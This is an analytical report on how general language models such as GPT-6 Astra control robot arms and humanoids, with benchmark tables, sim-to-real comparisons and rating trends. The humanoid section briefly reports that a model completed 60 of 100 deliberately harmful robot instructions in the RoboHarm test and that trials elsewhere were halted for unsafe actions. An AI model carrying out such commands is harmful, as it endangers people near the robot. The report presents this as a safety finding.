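A robot score depends on the model, the body and the interface together. Berman and colleagues publish a combined score for each model, which rises from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. This score is a fair way to compare generations on the same tests, but it averages over bodies and interfaces on which the models performed very differently. A score of 0.389 therefore doesn't mean that Mythos Preview can do 39% of physical work, and extending the trend to 1 wouldn't show when models will reach any particular physical capability.

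The clearest measurement of the interface's effect comes from Stanford. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VIA*, built a visual workspace in which a model positions a virtual gripper on the screen, checks how it looks against the scene, and adjusts it before the robot moves. For comparison, they gave the same models the same views and the same robot controller, but sent every command straight to the robot. The models attempted six simulated tabletop tasks ten times each:

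| Model | Success without the workspace | Success with the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.3% | 85.0% |
| OpenAI Sol 5.6 | 25.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 100.0% |

Opus 4.8 easily beat Fable 5, a stronger model, when only Opus had the workspace. Most of the increase from 6.7% in one paper to 85% in a later one came from the workspace, so comparing the two figures would greatly overstate how much models improved.

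GPT-6 Astra gained little, but it had almost no room to improve on these tasks. On Wang and colleagues' harder tasks, it succeeded 34% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 22% in Anthropic's, so the surrounding software still made a difference. The model matters too. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 22.48% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.88% for GPT-5.5 through the same interface.

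A high score may also partly reflect the work of the people who wrote the robot's control functions. Fu and colleagues gave twelve models sets of ready-made functions for controlling a robot, ranging from ones that did most of the job to ones that did very little. The more the functions did, the more often the models succeeded. With only the basic functions and a single try, no model matched human experts, who had the same functions but could debug their programs first. A score that depends on elaborate functions carries over to a new job only if somebody writes functions for that job too. Testing a model with no help can underestimate what it would do in practice, because a company deploying it would almost certainly supply a walking policy or a vision-language-action model (VLA).

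Berman and colleagues published their results before GPT-6 Astra came out, so a forecaster needs to check every claim about models' limits against later tests. The claim about arms is already out of date. By October, *OpenRUA* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 completed 87.0% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO, a variant of the same benchmark, with no trained robot policy. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) estimated that performance on physical arms under direct control doubled every 53.9 days between July and October.

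The claim about legs has held up better. In the Galbot Team's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed all five attempts to get a simulated robot through an obstacle course. Each call to the model took about 40 seconds, and the simulator had to be paused during each call.

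## What general language models now do with robots

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and advertised it mainly as a model that could operate a computer. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm and paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt it had produced a good painting. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes many similar videos, in which the model sliced cucumbers and drove a car around a car park. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the model look capable, but outside testers soon began counting its failures as well as its successes.

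Earlier language models mostly made plans for robots. Google's SayCan system, from April 2022, used one to break a job like cleaning up a spill into steps, such as fetching a rag, and relied on other software to carry them out. GPT-6 Astra can specify exactly where the gripper should go next, but it pauses for seconds before each movement. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that the model was "not very useful" for now but had "kind of shocked people".

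### How the control loop works

A general model moves an arm by going round the same loop many times. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight physical robots. In RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, each turn of the loop went like this:

1. The model receives three camera images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the measured joint angles and gripper positions.
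2. It reasons about what to do next.
3. It outputs a target for each gripper, consisting of a position in metres, an orientation, and an instruction to open or close. The target can be at most 5 cm and about 20 degrees away from the gripper's current pose.
4. Conventional software computes the joint angles that would put the gripper there, and the motors move the joints.
5. The cameras take new images, and the model compares the result with what it intended.

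A reach of 40 cm therefore takes at least eight targets.

Roboticists call the calculation in step 4 inverse kinematics, because it works backwards from where the hand should be to how far each joint must bend. Suppose an arm has two segments, each 30 cm long, and the target is 42 cm from the shoulder. By Pythagoras' theorem, the elbow must form about a right angle, since 30² + 30² is roughly 42². The shoulder then turns until the hand is on the target. Real arms have more joints, but good software for this calculation has existed for decades.

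Leaving the calculation of joint angles to software helps. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo was 15.6% when it gave a position, 9.7% when Cai and colleagues made it output joint angles itself, and 18.1% when it could give a direction and a distance instead of a position.

The new look in step 5 also matters. RoboColiseum, a simulated test published on 20 October 2026, measured performance with some of the feedback removed. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from a Chinese AI news site, when the software stopped reporting how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of earlier steps, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and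 then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Berman and colleagues had found in July that most models made little use of earlier steps, so either newer models use them better or this task depends on them more.

General language models are still too slow to control a robot's legs directly. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from another Chinese AI news site, mentions an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 Hz. It ran for only five seconds because the model couldn't keep up. Humanoid tests therefore rely on ready-made controllers for balance and walking. The table shows how the work was divided in several tests, including physical arm trials by the group Robocurve.

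| Test | What the model specified | What computed the movement |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, two simulated arms | Gripper position and orientation | Inverse kinematics |
| Robocurve, physical arm | Gripper position | Inverse kinematics |
| SIMPLE, simulated humanoid | Targets for joints, body and walking | Whole-body controllers |
| Unitree G1, physical humanoid, handling objects | Arm joint angles; hand open or closed | Existing motor controllers |
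| Unitree G1, physical humanoid, walking | Speed and direction | The manufacturer's walking controller |

### Near-perfect scores in simulation

Before most tests in simulation, Cai and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra study the successful demonstrations that developers use to train policies. The model's weights stayed fixed, but it wrote a package of notes, reference movements and small Python programs, which it consulted while attempting the task in new scenes.

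The other advantage was extra time. Each benchmark limits the number of steps in an attempt, and Cai and colleagues allowed up to ten times as many. If the model hadn't succeeded within the usual limit, it continued from where it was. The simulator paused while the model was reasoning.

The table gives success rates in per cent. "Best earlier result" means the best result published by 12 October 2026. On LIBERO-PRO and R2R, that result also came from GPT-6 Astra, running in other researchers' software.

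| Benchmark | What the robot does | Best earlier result | Standard steps | Up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | Household jobs in clutter, one arm | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO | Altered versions of standard household jobs | 92.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Long chains of household jobs | 44.0 | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| SIMPLE | Humanoid walking and handling objects | 92.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
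| DexJoCo | Tool use with robot hands | 40.3 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| VLN-CE RxR | Following written directions | 76.5 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| VLN-CE R2R | Following written directions | 81.3 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| RoboDojo | Two-armed tasks, many needing precision | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| RoboLab | Tabletop jobs, with no demonstrations | 42.9 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| Bench2Dex | Two robot hands working together | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
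| BEHAVIOR | Complete household activities | 14.8 | 37.0 | Not tested |
| LHPR-VLN | Journeys with several stages | 5.3 | 21.1 | 28.9 |

GPT-6 Astra completed 786 of 800 attempts on LIBERO-PRO within the standard limit. Comparing this with the 5.5% success rate of Berman and colleagues' best model on the original LIBERO tasks would exaggerate the progress, because that model had no demonstrations to study and its simulator didn't pause while the model chose its actions.

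GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo depended heavily on the setup. It succeeded 15.6% of the time without demonstrations and just under 30% after studying them. When Physical Intelligence's VLA, π0.5, also proposed movements for it to accept or correct, the rate rose to 54.2%, although π0.5 alone managed only 6.9%. (In Berman and colleagues' tests, by contrast, general models had made a competent VLA worse.) With demonstrations and ten times as many steps, but no VLA, Astra reached 81.9%.

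Studying demonstrations also raised success on four of the SIMPLE tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. Demonstrations help most when the test closely resembles them. RoboLab provided none, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded there 57.1% of the time within the standard limit. RoboLab may simply be harder than LIBERO, but its 57% is probably a better guide than LIBERO's 98% to how the model would do on an unfamiliar job.

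On the two long LIBERO benchmarks, the software also gave the model the locations of objects, which a physical robot would have to work out for itself. RoboDojo and LIBERO-PRO did not provide this information. Researchers also disagree about how useful demonstrations are. Cai and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration lowered GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo. Perhaps the model tends to copy a single demonstration but can learn from ten if it has time to turn them into tested programs.

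Extra steps didn't help when the model couldn't identify what was wrong. In a jigsaw task, GPT-6 Astra reported that the four pieces formed the required rectangle, but when the test didn't end, it kept adjusting them until it had pulled them apart. Some mistakes were also impossible to undo. The model tipped over a cup while pouring, stood it up and carried on, but the liquid was already on the table. In another task, after storing a laptop and hanging up headphones, it went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

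### The same model on physical robots

Cai and colleagues removed both advantages in the physical tests. GPT-6 Astra had no demonstrations, but it did have notes written by a person on details such as camera positions and joint limits and, on some robots, where to grasp an object. Each attempt had a time limit, normally 60 minutes, instead of a step limit. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged whether the task was done.

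The same model controlled all eight robots, which included single arms, two-armed robots, a pair of dexterous hands, two wheeled machines and a humanoid. Its success depended mostly on the task. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts. One arm folded cloth in 2 of 4 attempts, and a wheeled robot succeeded in 9 of 23 navigation and search attempts. The model failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots.

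These samples are small. A robot that could insert a plug 20% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of failing 11 times in a row. A robot that could pick and place objects 80% of the time would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least 17 times out of 18.

Robocurve's trials show the same contrast. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra on Robotic Manipulation*, by Menon, Machcha and colleagues, was published on 4 September, the day after the model's release. According to 机器之心, GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Across both groups' trials, 36 of 38 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects succeeded, but only 2 of 31 attempts to fit one object into another did. Fitting depends on contact forces that cameras show poorly.

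GPT-6 Astra sometimes found its own way around a limitation. When a gripper holds a flower by the stem, its wrist camera can't see the mouth of the vase below, so a one-armed robot dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until its camera could see the vase, then put the flower in. A policy would be unlikely to learn this from teleoperation, because human operators can usually see the scene themselves and have no reason to move a camera.

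On the humanoid, a Unitree G1, the model picked up an object and dropped it in the right place in two of three attempts. At a separate task, it turned, walked up to a target and stopped in all three attempts. Cai and colleagues didn't test the two skills together, so the results don't show that it could walk across a room and fetch something.

Safety is another reason for an operator to stay nearby. Cai and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues had to halt their physical trials because of unsafe actions. They also cite RoboHarm, a Robocurve test published on 18 September, in which GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful instructions for a robot arm and refused only two.

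The paper has a commercial connection. Its homepage is on the website of SenseNova, a family of AI models, and one contributor's company, Daxiao Robotics, sells ACE-Brain-0.6, which competes with GPT-6 Astra. Gasgoo's *Daxiao Robotics releases ACE-Brain-0.6, outperforming GPT-6 Astra in six benchmarks* (2026) reported the product's launch on 21 October. A competitor might want to show that GPT-6 Astra fails on real robots, but the paper also gives GPT-6 Astra some very good scores in simulation, and Robocurve found the same weakness at fitting parts together.

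### Why the scores differ

The simulation-to-real gap may not explain the whole difference, because the physical tests also removed the demonstrations, replaced unpenalized extra steps with a time limit, and used different tasks. Each of these changes could lower the score even if the simulator were perfect.

Retries are harmless in simulation, but they cut some of the physical trials short. Two of the three plug attempts on one arm ended when a joint collision triggered a fault that the model could not recover from. The finger joints of a dexterous hand stalled during repeated grasps and reached 62°C. Overheating in a wheeled robot's torso ended both of its attempts to collect flowers.

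The model is also slow. In RoboDojo, where the standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, it took an average of 55 minutes to compute what to do. This delay has no effect in a paused simulator, but on the physical G1, computation took up about 90% of each run, and one attempt at handling an object lasted over an hour.

The lack of demonstrations also mattered, at least for controlling hands. A two-armed robot with dexterous hands failed all three grasping attempts when GPT-6 Astra had to work out the finger movements itself, but succeeded in all three when a person had written the grasps in advance.

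Cai and colleagues then built a simulated one-bedroom flat and tested GPT-6 Astra in it. The model had none of the usual demonstrations, received requests such as making breakfast, and had to act while the simulation kept running. It opened the refrigerator to put away some milk and left the door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the egg was charred by the time it did so. It kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed.

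These were a handful of episodes, with no success rate, but the model that scored almost perfectly on the LIBERO benchmarks failed in a simulator once it had to learn for itself and act in time. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the test conditions, and better simulated physics alone wouldn't close it. Models that are faster or need fewer examples would help.

How much a forecaster should discount a simulated score also depends on the task. Scores for picking up and placing rigid objects seem to need little or no discount, since the physical success rate was about 95%. For fitting parts together, success in simulation is still very weak evidence of physical success.

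### Two arms and two months

XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, runs a physical benchmark called Ember-0, in which a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that XDOF can run all 480 attempts in a day on six identical workstations. People then label the substeps, failed grasps and collisions.

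GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% across the 16 tasks in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2% in November. Each average covers 480 attempts, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The gain also didn't come from just one or two tasks. Some of the tasks require working out how objects will behave, such as pulling a towel to bring a soft toy within reach, or tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl.

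GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt on this benchmark. Earlier models failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. These are advances, but a first success meets only the demonstration milestone, and an average of 41.2% means that most attempts still fail.

XDOF expects models to reach the top of its benchmark soon. OpenAI publicised the result, and its president, Greg Brockman, praised the model's robotics skills. Both companies gain from the attention, but XDOF repeated its trials and labelled the failures, so its figures are much stronger evidence than a video.

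### A humanoid with chores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run two robot benchmarks. In the first, AA-Robotics v0.1, run in October 2026, models controlled physical robot arms in the company's laboratory. Cai and colleagues list it among several tests in which models performed unreliably and took a lot of time and money. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces the second, November's AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, in which coding agents control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

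The robot has ten tasks. Before each one, the model practises in five scenes and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each time from the same saved files. This tests learning more fairly than giving the model demonstrations, because the model has to gather the experience itself. A physical robot would need somebody to reset the room after each practice run.

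| Model | Score out of 100 | Complete successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The score is higher than the number of successes because unfinished attempts earn partial credit. For a forecaster interested in reliability, the number of successes, 61, is more useful than the score. The results for individual tasks also matter, because they differ enormously and the average doesn't show this.

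Every model succeeded in every navigation attempt, reaching the goal without disturbing a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at three other tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the remaining six tasks, which include watering plants and carrying a box to a shelf.

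The models did poorly at household chores. In the dishwasher task, the robot had to move one dish from a table to the rack, and the models together managed this in five of 90 attempts. The laundry task was to move everything from a chair into a washing machine, and no model finished with even one item in the drum.

The conveyor result is surprising given the plug failures, since both tasks involve fitting one object into another. The simulator may not explain the difference, because GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the model that failed with the plugs and had five practice runs. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on physical plugs, with the same amount of practice, would show how much of the improvement carries over to physical tasks.

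The models did far better on the piano and abacus tasks than on loading a dishwasher. The piano and abacus tasks demand more reasoning but less complicated handling, so the result fits Moravec's paradox, although Narayanan could fairly object that ten tasks chosen by one company are not a representative sample.

### Against dedicated robot models

General models have overtaken dedicated robot models in some rankings, but not on every kind of task. Soon after its release, GPT-6 Astra briefly held first place on RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) ranks language models first and second on an index that combines several benchmarks. Playground offers to evaluate developers' models, so it benefits from interest in such rankings.

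Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall on RoboColiseum in October, effectively tying with GPT-6 Astra at 75.99%. 新智元 reports that the general models were much better than dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding where things were. But all four general models finished behind a dedicated policy called Paimon at general handling, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

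In one failure, the model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly and couldn't lift it properly. Once the instructions mentioned the handles, the robot picked up the pot with both hands. Writing a hint takes much less work than collecting new demonstrations, so a forecaster should treat a failure like this as a smaller obstacle than one that no instructions can fix.

### What works, and how often

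In the table, "dependable" means at least nine successes in ten. Warehouse robots had already exceeded a higher rate, 99%, at picking goods. The physical samples are also much smaller.

| Status | Task | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | Picking up and placing rigid objects | Physical robots, autumn 2026 | 17 of 18; 19 of 20 |
| Dependable | Household arm tasks, after studying demonstrations | Simulation, autumn 2026 | 786 of 800 |
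| Dependable | Walking to a goal without disturbing a package | Simulated humanoid, November 2026 | Every attempt, by every model |
| Dependable | Toy piano, abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart | Simulated humanoid, November 2026 | Every attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Partly working | Tabletop jobs without demonstrations | Simulation, autumn 2026 | 57.1% |
| Partly working | Folding cloth | Physical arm, autumn 2026 | 2 of 4 |
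| Partly working | Sixteen varied two-armed tasks | Physical arms, November 2026 | 41.2% on average |
| Partly working | Navigation and search | Physical wheeled robot, autumn 2026 | 9 of 23 |
| Partly working | Complete household activities | Simulation, autumn 2026 | 37.0% |
| Failing | Fitting a puzzle piece into its recess | Physical arm, September 2026 | 2 of 20 |
| Failing | Inserting a plug | Three physical robots, autumn 2026 | 0 of 11 |
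| Failing | Putting a dish in a dishwasher | Simulated humanoid, November 2026 | 5 dishes in 90 attempts, all models |
| Failing | Loading a washing machine | Simulated humanoid, November 2026 | No items left in the drum by any model |

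## Whether robot skill follows coding and reasoning skill

For models released before October 2026, a forecaster could have predicted robot control skill fairly well from the trend in coding and reasoning skill. But the two best general models of November control robots much better than their coding scores would suggest, and nobody outside the companies that trained them knows exactly why.

The best data come from the Robot Intelligence Index, in which Playground combines results from several benchmarks into one rating for each model. (Playground sells evaluations, but it does publish its slower trend alongside the fast one.)

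### What the rating means

A model with a 400-point lead over a rival has ten-to-one odds of outscoring it on the same benchmark, so it would score higher on ten benchmarks out of eleven. The odds (wins divided by losses) are 10 raised to the power of the lead divided by 400, and they double with about every 120 points.

In October 2024 the best policy in the index was Physical Intelligence's π0, with a rating of about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, has a rating of 2051. Its lead of about 800 points implies odds of about 100 to 1 that it beats π0. Measuring such odds directly would take hundreds of benchmarks that both models had attempted. A rating scale avoids this by chaining comparisons. If A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, the scale puts A ahead of C at 100 to 1.

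GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of beating π0 are 100 to 1, but it averaged only 41.2% on XDOF's two-armed tasks. The odds describe how likely one model is to outscore another, not how likely it is to finish a task. If one model completed 3% of the tasks on every benchmark and another completed 2%, then with enough attempts the first would win every comparison and build up an enormous lead while still failing 97% of the time.

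Chatbot rankings have the same limitation. In Chatbot Arena, people pick the better of two models' answers, and *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* says the resulting rating gives an idea of how competitive each model is with the alternatives. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different method, borrowed from school exams, that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty separately. A forecaster could learn more from such an index, because it would help show whether a model was good enough for a hard task or only better than its rivals.

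### Five months or five weeks

The leading model's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months over two years, and about every five weeks from September 2026. Playground fitted the two-year trend to data that include this surge, so the pace before September was nearer one doubling every six months. That earlier progress was uneven, and between August 2025 and August 2026 the odds grew only 2.4 times, or one doubling every nine or ten months. They then grew more than ninefold in three months.

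The five-week figure depends heavily on two releases. GPT-6 Astra and the three models that shared the lead with it in the autumn all had odds of around 20 to 1. Then Claude Fable 5.2 reached 50 to 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra 104 to 1, adding 281 points in eight days. A trend fitted in early November, starting from GPT-6 Astra's release, would have shown a gain of about 36 points in nine weeks, or a doubling roughly every seven months, which would have looked like a slowdown.

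The improvement is real, but three months of data can't establish a rate. The fit starts on 1 September, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, and choosing a start date after seeing the data can make a trend look steeper. A forecaster can test the five-week pace in late January 2027. The leader should have a rating of about 2290 by then if that pace holds, or about 2105 at the five-month pace.

Playground also reports a measure that is more useful to forecasters, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time on five benchmarks tracked since January 2025. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. If it kept rising at the recent pace, it would reach 100% in under ten months, compared with about seven years at the earlier pace. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on those three months, and neither version is a sensible forecast,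 since the remaining tasks are probably the hardest.

Dedicated robot models also improved in the autumn, but only at the slower two-year pace. Better robots or easier benchmarks would have helped these models too, so the surge seems to come from improvements in the general models.

### How closely robot control tracks coding

Playground compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their average percentile on 13 independent coding benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

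That correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that learning to code teaches a model to handle objects. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so robot ratings would probably also correlate with scores in translation or chemistry. The models also control these robots by writing code, so a model that codes poorly is at a disadvantage even if it understands the physical world well.

To see which models did better than their coding scores predict, Playground fitted a line to the 13 models released before 1 October.

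| Model | Points above the line | Equivalent increase in odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 | 9 times |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (rated on one robot benchmark) | 237 | 4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 | 3 times |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro are both close to the line. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose 20 points, from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose only 70 points. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose 7 points, from 79 to 86, and the robot rating rose 317 points.

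The 100-point cap on percentiles doesn't seem to explain why GPT-6.2 Astra is so far above the line. Because the rating has no such cap, the true relationship could get steeper near the top, and a straight line would then exaggerate the gap. But Gemini 4 Carbon has almost the same coding percentile and isn't far above the line. The choice of coding benchmark doesn't matter much either. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 400 to 550 points above the trend on every benchmark that includes it, whereas the older models are typically within 90 to 160 points of the trend.

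Playground also controlled for general ability, using Artificial Analysis's broad index of language model performance. GPT-6.2 Astra was still 362 points above the trend, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 186 points above it. The trend was fitted to only thirteen older models, but both newer models stayed above it every time Playground resampled the thirteen.

The simulated humanoid test from Artificial Analysis also provides some outside support, since the three models in the table took its top three places. The test came out two days after the date of these ratings, so it can't have influenced them.

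### Why the newest models are above the line

General ability may carry over to robots in ways that coding benchmarks don't capture. In February, Rivière and Denain expected general models to take on the cognitive side of robot work, such as deciding where objects belong or keeping track of a plan. By the autumn, these models were also choosing the robots' movements.

OpenAI has reorganised around the idea that general AI ability carries over to robotics. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported for Fortune that in November the company disbanded its stand-alone robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. A spokesperson said that at the start of the year OpenAI's researchers had expected to build robot control on video-generation models like Sora, but that general models had since proved directly applicable. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie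 Mellon University, took the move to mean that OpenAI now considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

The reorganisation is weak evidence about what caused the jump. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs and had already dropped Sora. Putting robotics researchers in the group that builds the general models also makes it easier to train those models on robot data. Even a company that believed in deliberate training might therefore have done the same.

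Robot companies disagree about whether software AI capability transfers to robots, and their views mostly match what they sell. 定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026), an article from a Chinese business outlet, quotes Wang Qian, whose company makes dedicated robot models, as doubting that general intelligence from other fields will carry over to robots. Wang Xingxing, whose company Unitree sells robot bodies, thinks next year's GPT-7 could solve the whole problem.

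Better spatial vision could also explain the gap. The index that Playground used to control for general ability covers knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that became much better at judging distances from a picture might barely score higher on the index. Playground's results for precision tasks fit this explanation. They showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, although coding improved a great deal. In the next three months, the leader's odds on these tasks rose 21-fold, compared with about ninefold overall.

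GPT-6 Astra showed signs of this spatial understanding when the Tsinghua University roboticist Huazhe Xu had it put a flower in a vase. The bottom of the stem had been split so that the two halves spread apart and caught on the rim. The model pinched the halves together and then pushed them in. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) reports this test and two theories of where the ability came from. One is that OpenAI paid people to build 3D models and label paths through space. The other, from Li Tianyu of 源策未来, is that the model taught itself by writing programs in virtual environments and learning from the results.

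Li's theory shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. A model that practised by programming 3D scenes might learn a lot about space without improving on an ordinary coding test. It would then be far above Playground's line, even though its robot skill came from coding.

Playground suggests that laboratories have been fine-tuning their models for robot use, but notes that public results can't yet establish the cause. Sudden jumps between neighbouring versions support this view. On the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to *物理AI*, a stockbroker's research note (姚, 2026). General ability seldom rises that much from one minor version to the next. Changes in the software around the model might explain part of the jump, as they did in several earlier tests.

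### The report of ten million hours

The most specific evidence for deliberate training is a 5 November report by 定焦One that OpenAI had acquired about 10 million hours of robot-training data, or about 70% of the US supply, between September 2025 and August or September 2026. 定焦One attributes the figure to a recent industry survey by the Japanese bank Nomura. The article also states as fact that these data gave GPT-6 Astra its robot skills, but it offers no evidence that OpenAI trained the model on them.

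Nomura also used the same number in a demand forecast. According to 赵, in *野村谈人形机器人*, Nomura estimated in a report dated 5 July that the whole industry would need about 10 million hours of data a year once it was shipping 100,000 humanoids annually. Somebody may have confused this forecast with a record of purchases, or Nomura may have arrived at the same round number twice.

The quantity is large compared with other known collections. Most of the data in this market is probably first-person video, which people record with head-mounted cameras while doing ordinary jobs.

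| Collection | Hours |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported purchases in one year | About 10 million |
| Everything that the supplier Maxinsights has delivered, to all customers | Over 2 million |
| Nvidia's internal collection of human motion | 1 million |
| Data used to pretrain Nvidia's robot model GR00T 2 | About 436,000 |

The Maxinsights figure comes from 机器之心's *OpenAI把AI推向物理世界* (2026), a promotional article that calls the company the largest supplier of first-person data by total deliveries. OpenAI would have had to buy five times the Maxinsights figure in one year, so it would have needed many other suppliers. The size of Nvidia's collection comes from O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026), and the amount used for GR00T 2 comes from 姚. 定焦One also puts the industry's stock of cleaned, usable data in the millions of hours at most. Cleaning could greatly reduce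 ten million hours of raw video, so the two figures don't quite contradict each other.

A large company could probably afford to buy 10 million hours of data recorded without a robot. At Nomura's estimate of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, the data would cost 1 to 3 billion yuan, or roughly $140 million to $430 million. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter. The Chinese retailer JD.com has announced a plan to collect over 10 million hours of human video within two years.

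OpenAI clearly wants robot data. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) counted 27 robotics vacancies at the company on 19 September, up from 11 in May. Some were for managers and engineers who would collect data from a large fleet of continuously operating robots. Anyone hired for these jobs started too late to contribute to GPT-6 Astra, but the data they collect could be used to train models released in 2027. Other laboratories may soon do the same, since one data supplier told 定焦One that laboratories which used to ask only for prices had begun placing orders.

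It seems likely that OpenAI has bought robot data in bulk, but a forecaster shouldn't use the 10 million figure in a calculation. The timing would fit deliberate training, because data bought over the summer could have come too late for GPT-6 Astra but been used to train GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the larger gap. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't published what it trained either model on.

### What would settle the dispute

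Each explanation makes different predictions about the next models.

| Explanation | What the next models should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General ability carries over | Robot ratings rise with coding and reasoning at every laboratory, whether or not it buys robot data | More models like Gemini 4 Carbon, with large gains in coding and small ones in robot control |
| Better spatial vision | Robot ratings follow scores on picture tests of distance and position | The same models keep their lead when software gives every model the objects' exact locations |
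| Training on robot data | Sudden jumps at laboratories that start using such data, especially on tasks like the recorded ones | An equally large lead on machines and tasks that nobody has recorded |

The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model, one with robot data and one without, and compare them on the same robots. Only a laboratory can run this test, and none has published such a comparison for its leading model.

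Outsiders can run weaker tests. Playground could add a test of spatial vision to its analysis, as it did with general ability, and see whether the gap disappears. But if it did, that might only mean that robot data had improved the models' vision. Another option is to test the models on an unfamiliar robot arm, but the task would have to be new too, because video of human hands isn't tied to any particular robot. The pinball game that Berman and colleagues invented would be a good candidate, since people have had little reason to film it.

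The evidence so far suggests that general ability explains much of the ranking among the older models, and that deliberate training is the most likely cause of November's jump. The main evidence is Gemini 4 Carbon, whose large gain in coding should have brought a larger gain in robot control if general ability were enough. Google DeepMind has a separate line of robot models, Gemini Robotics, and may have kept most of its robot data for those.

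Future progress depends on what is driving the gains in robot skill. If the driver is general ability, robots should keep improving as long as language models do, and the conversion lag could be short. If the gains come instead from training on robot data for the first time, each laboratory may get one large jump, followed by slower gains as it runs out of easily collected data. A laboratory that made the jump later would be catching up with the leader without raising the highest level of robot skill.

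### Nine in ten of the hardest tasks

The best language model now finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with physical robots. Playground projects that in a year the top system will finish about nine in ten if the pace since September holds, or about a quarter at the slower two-year pace.

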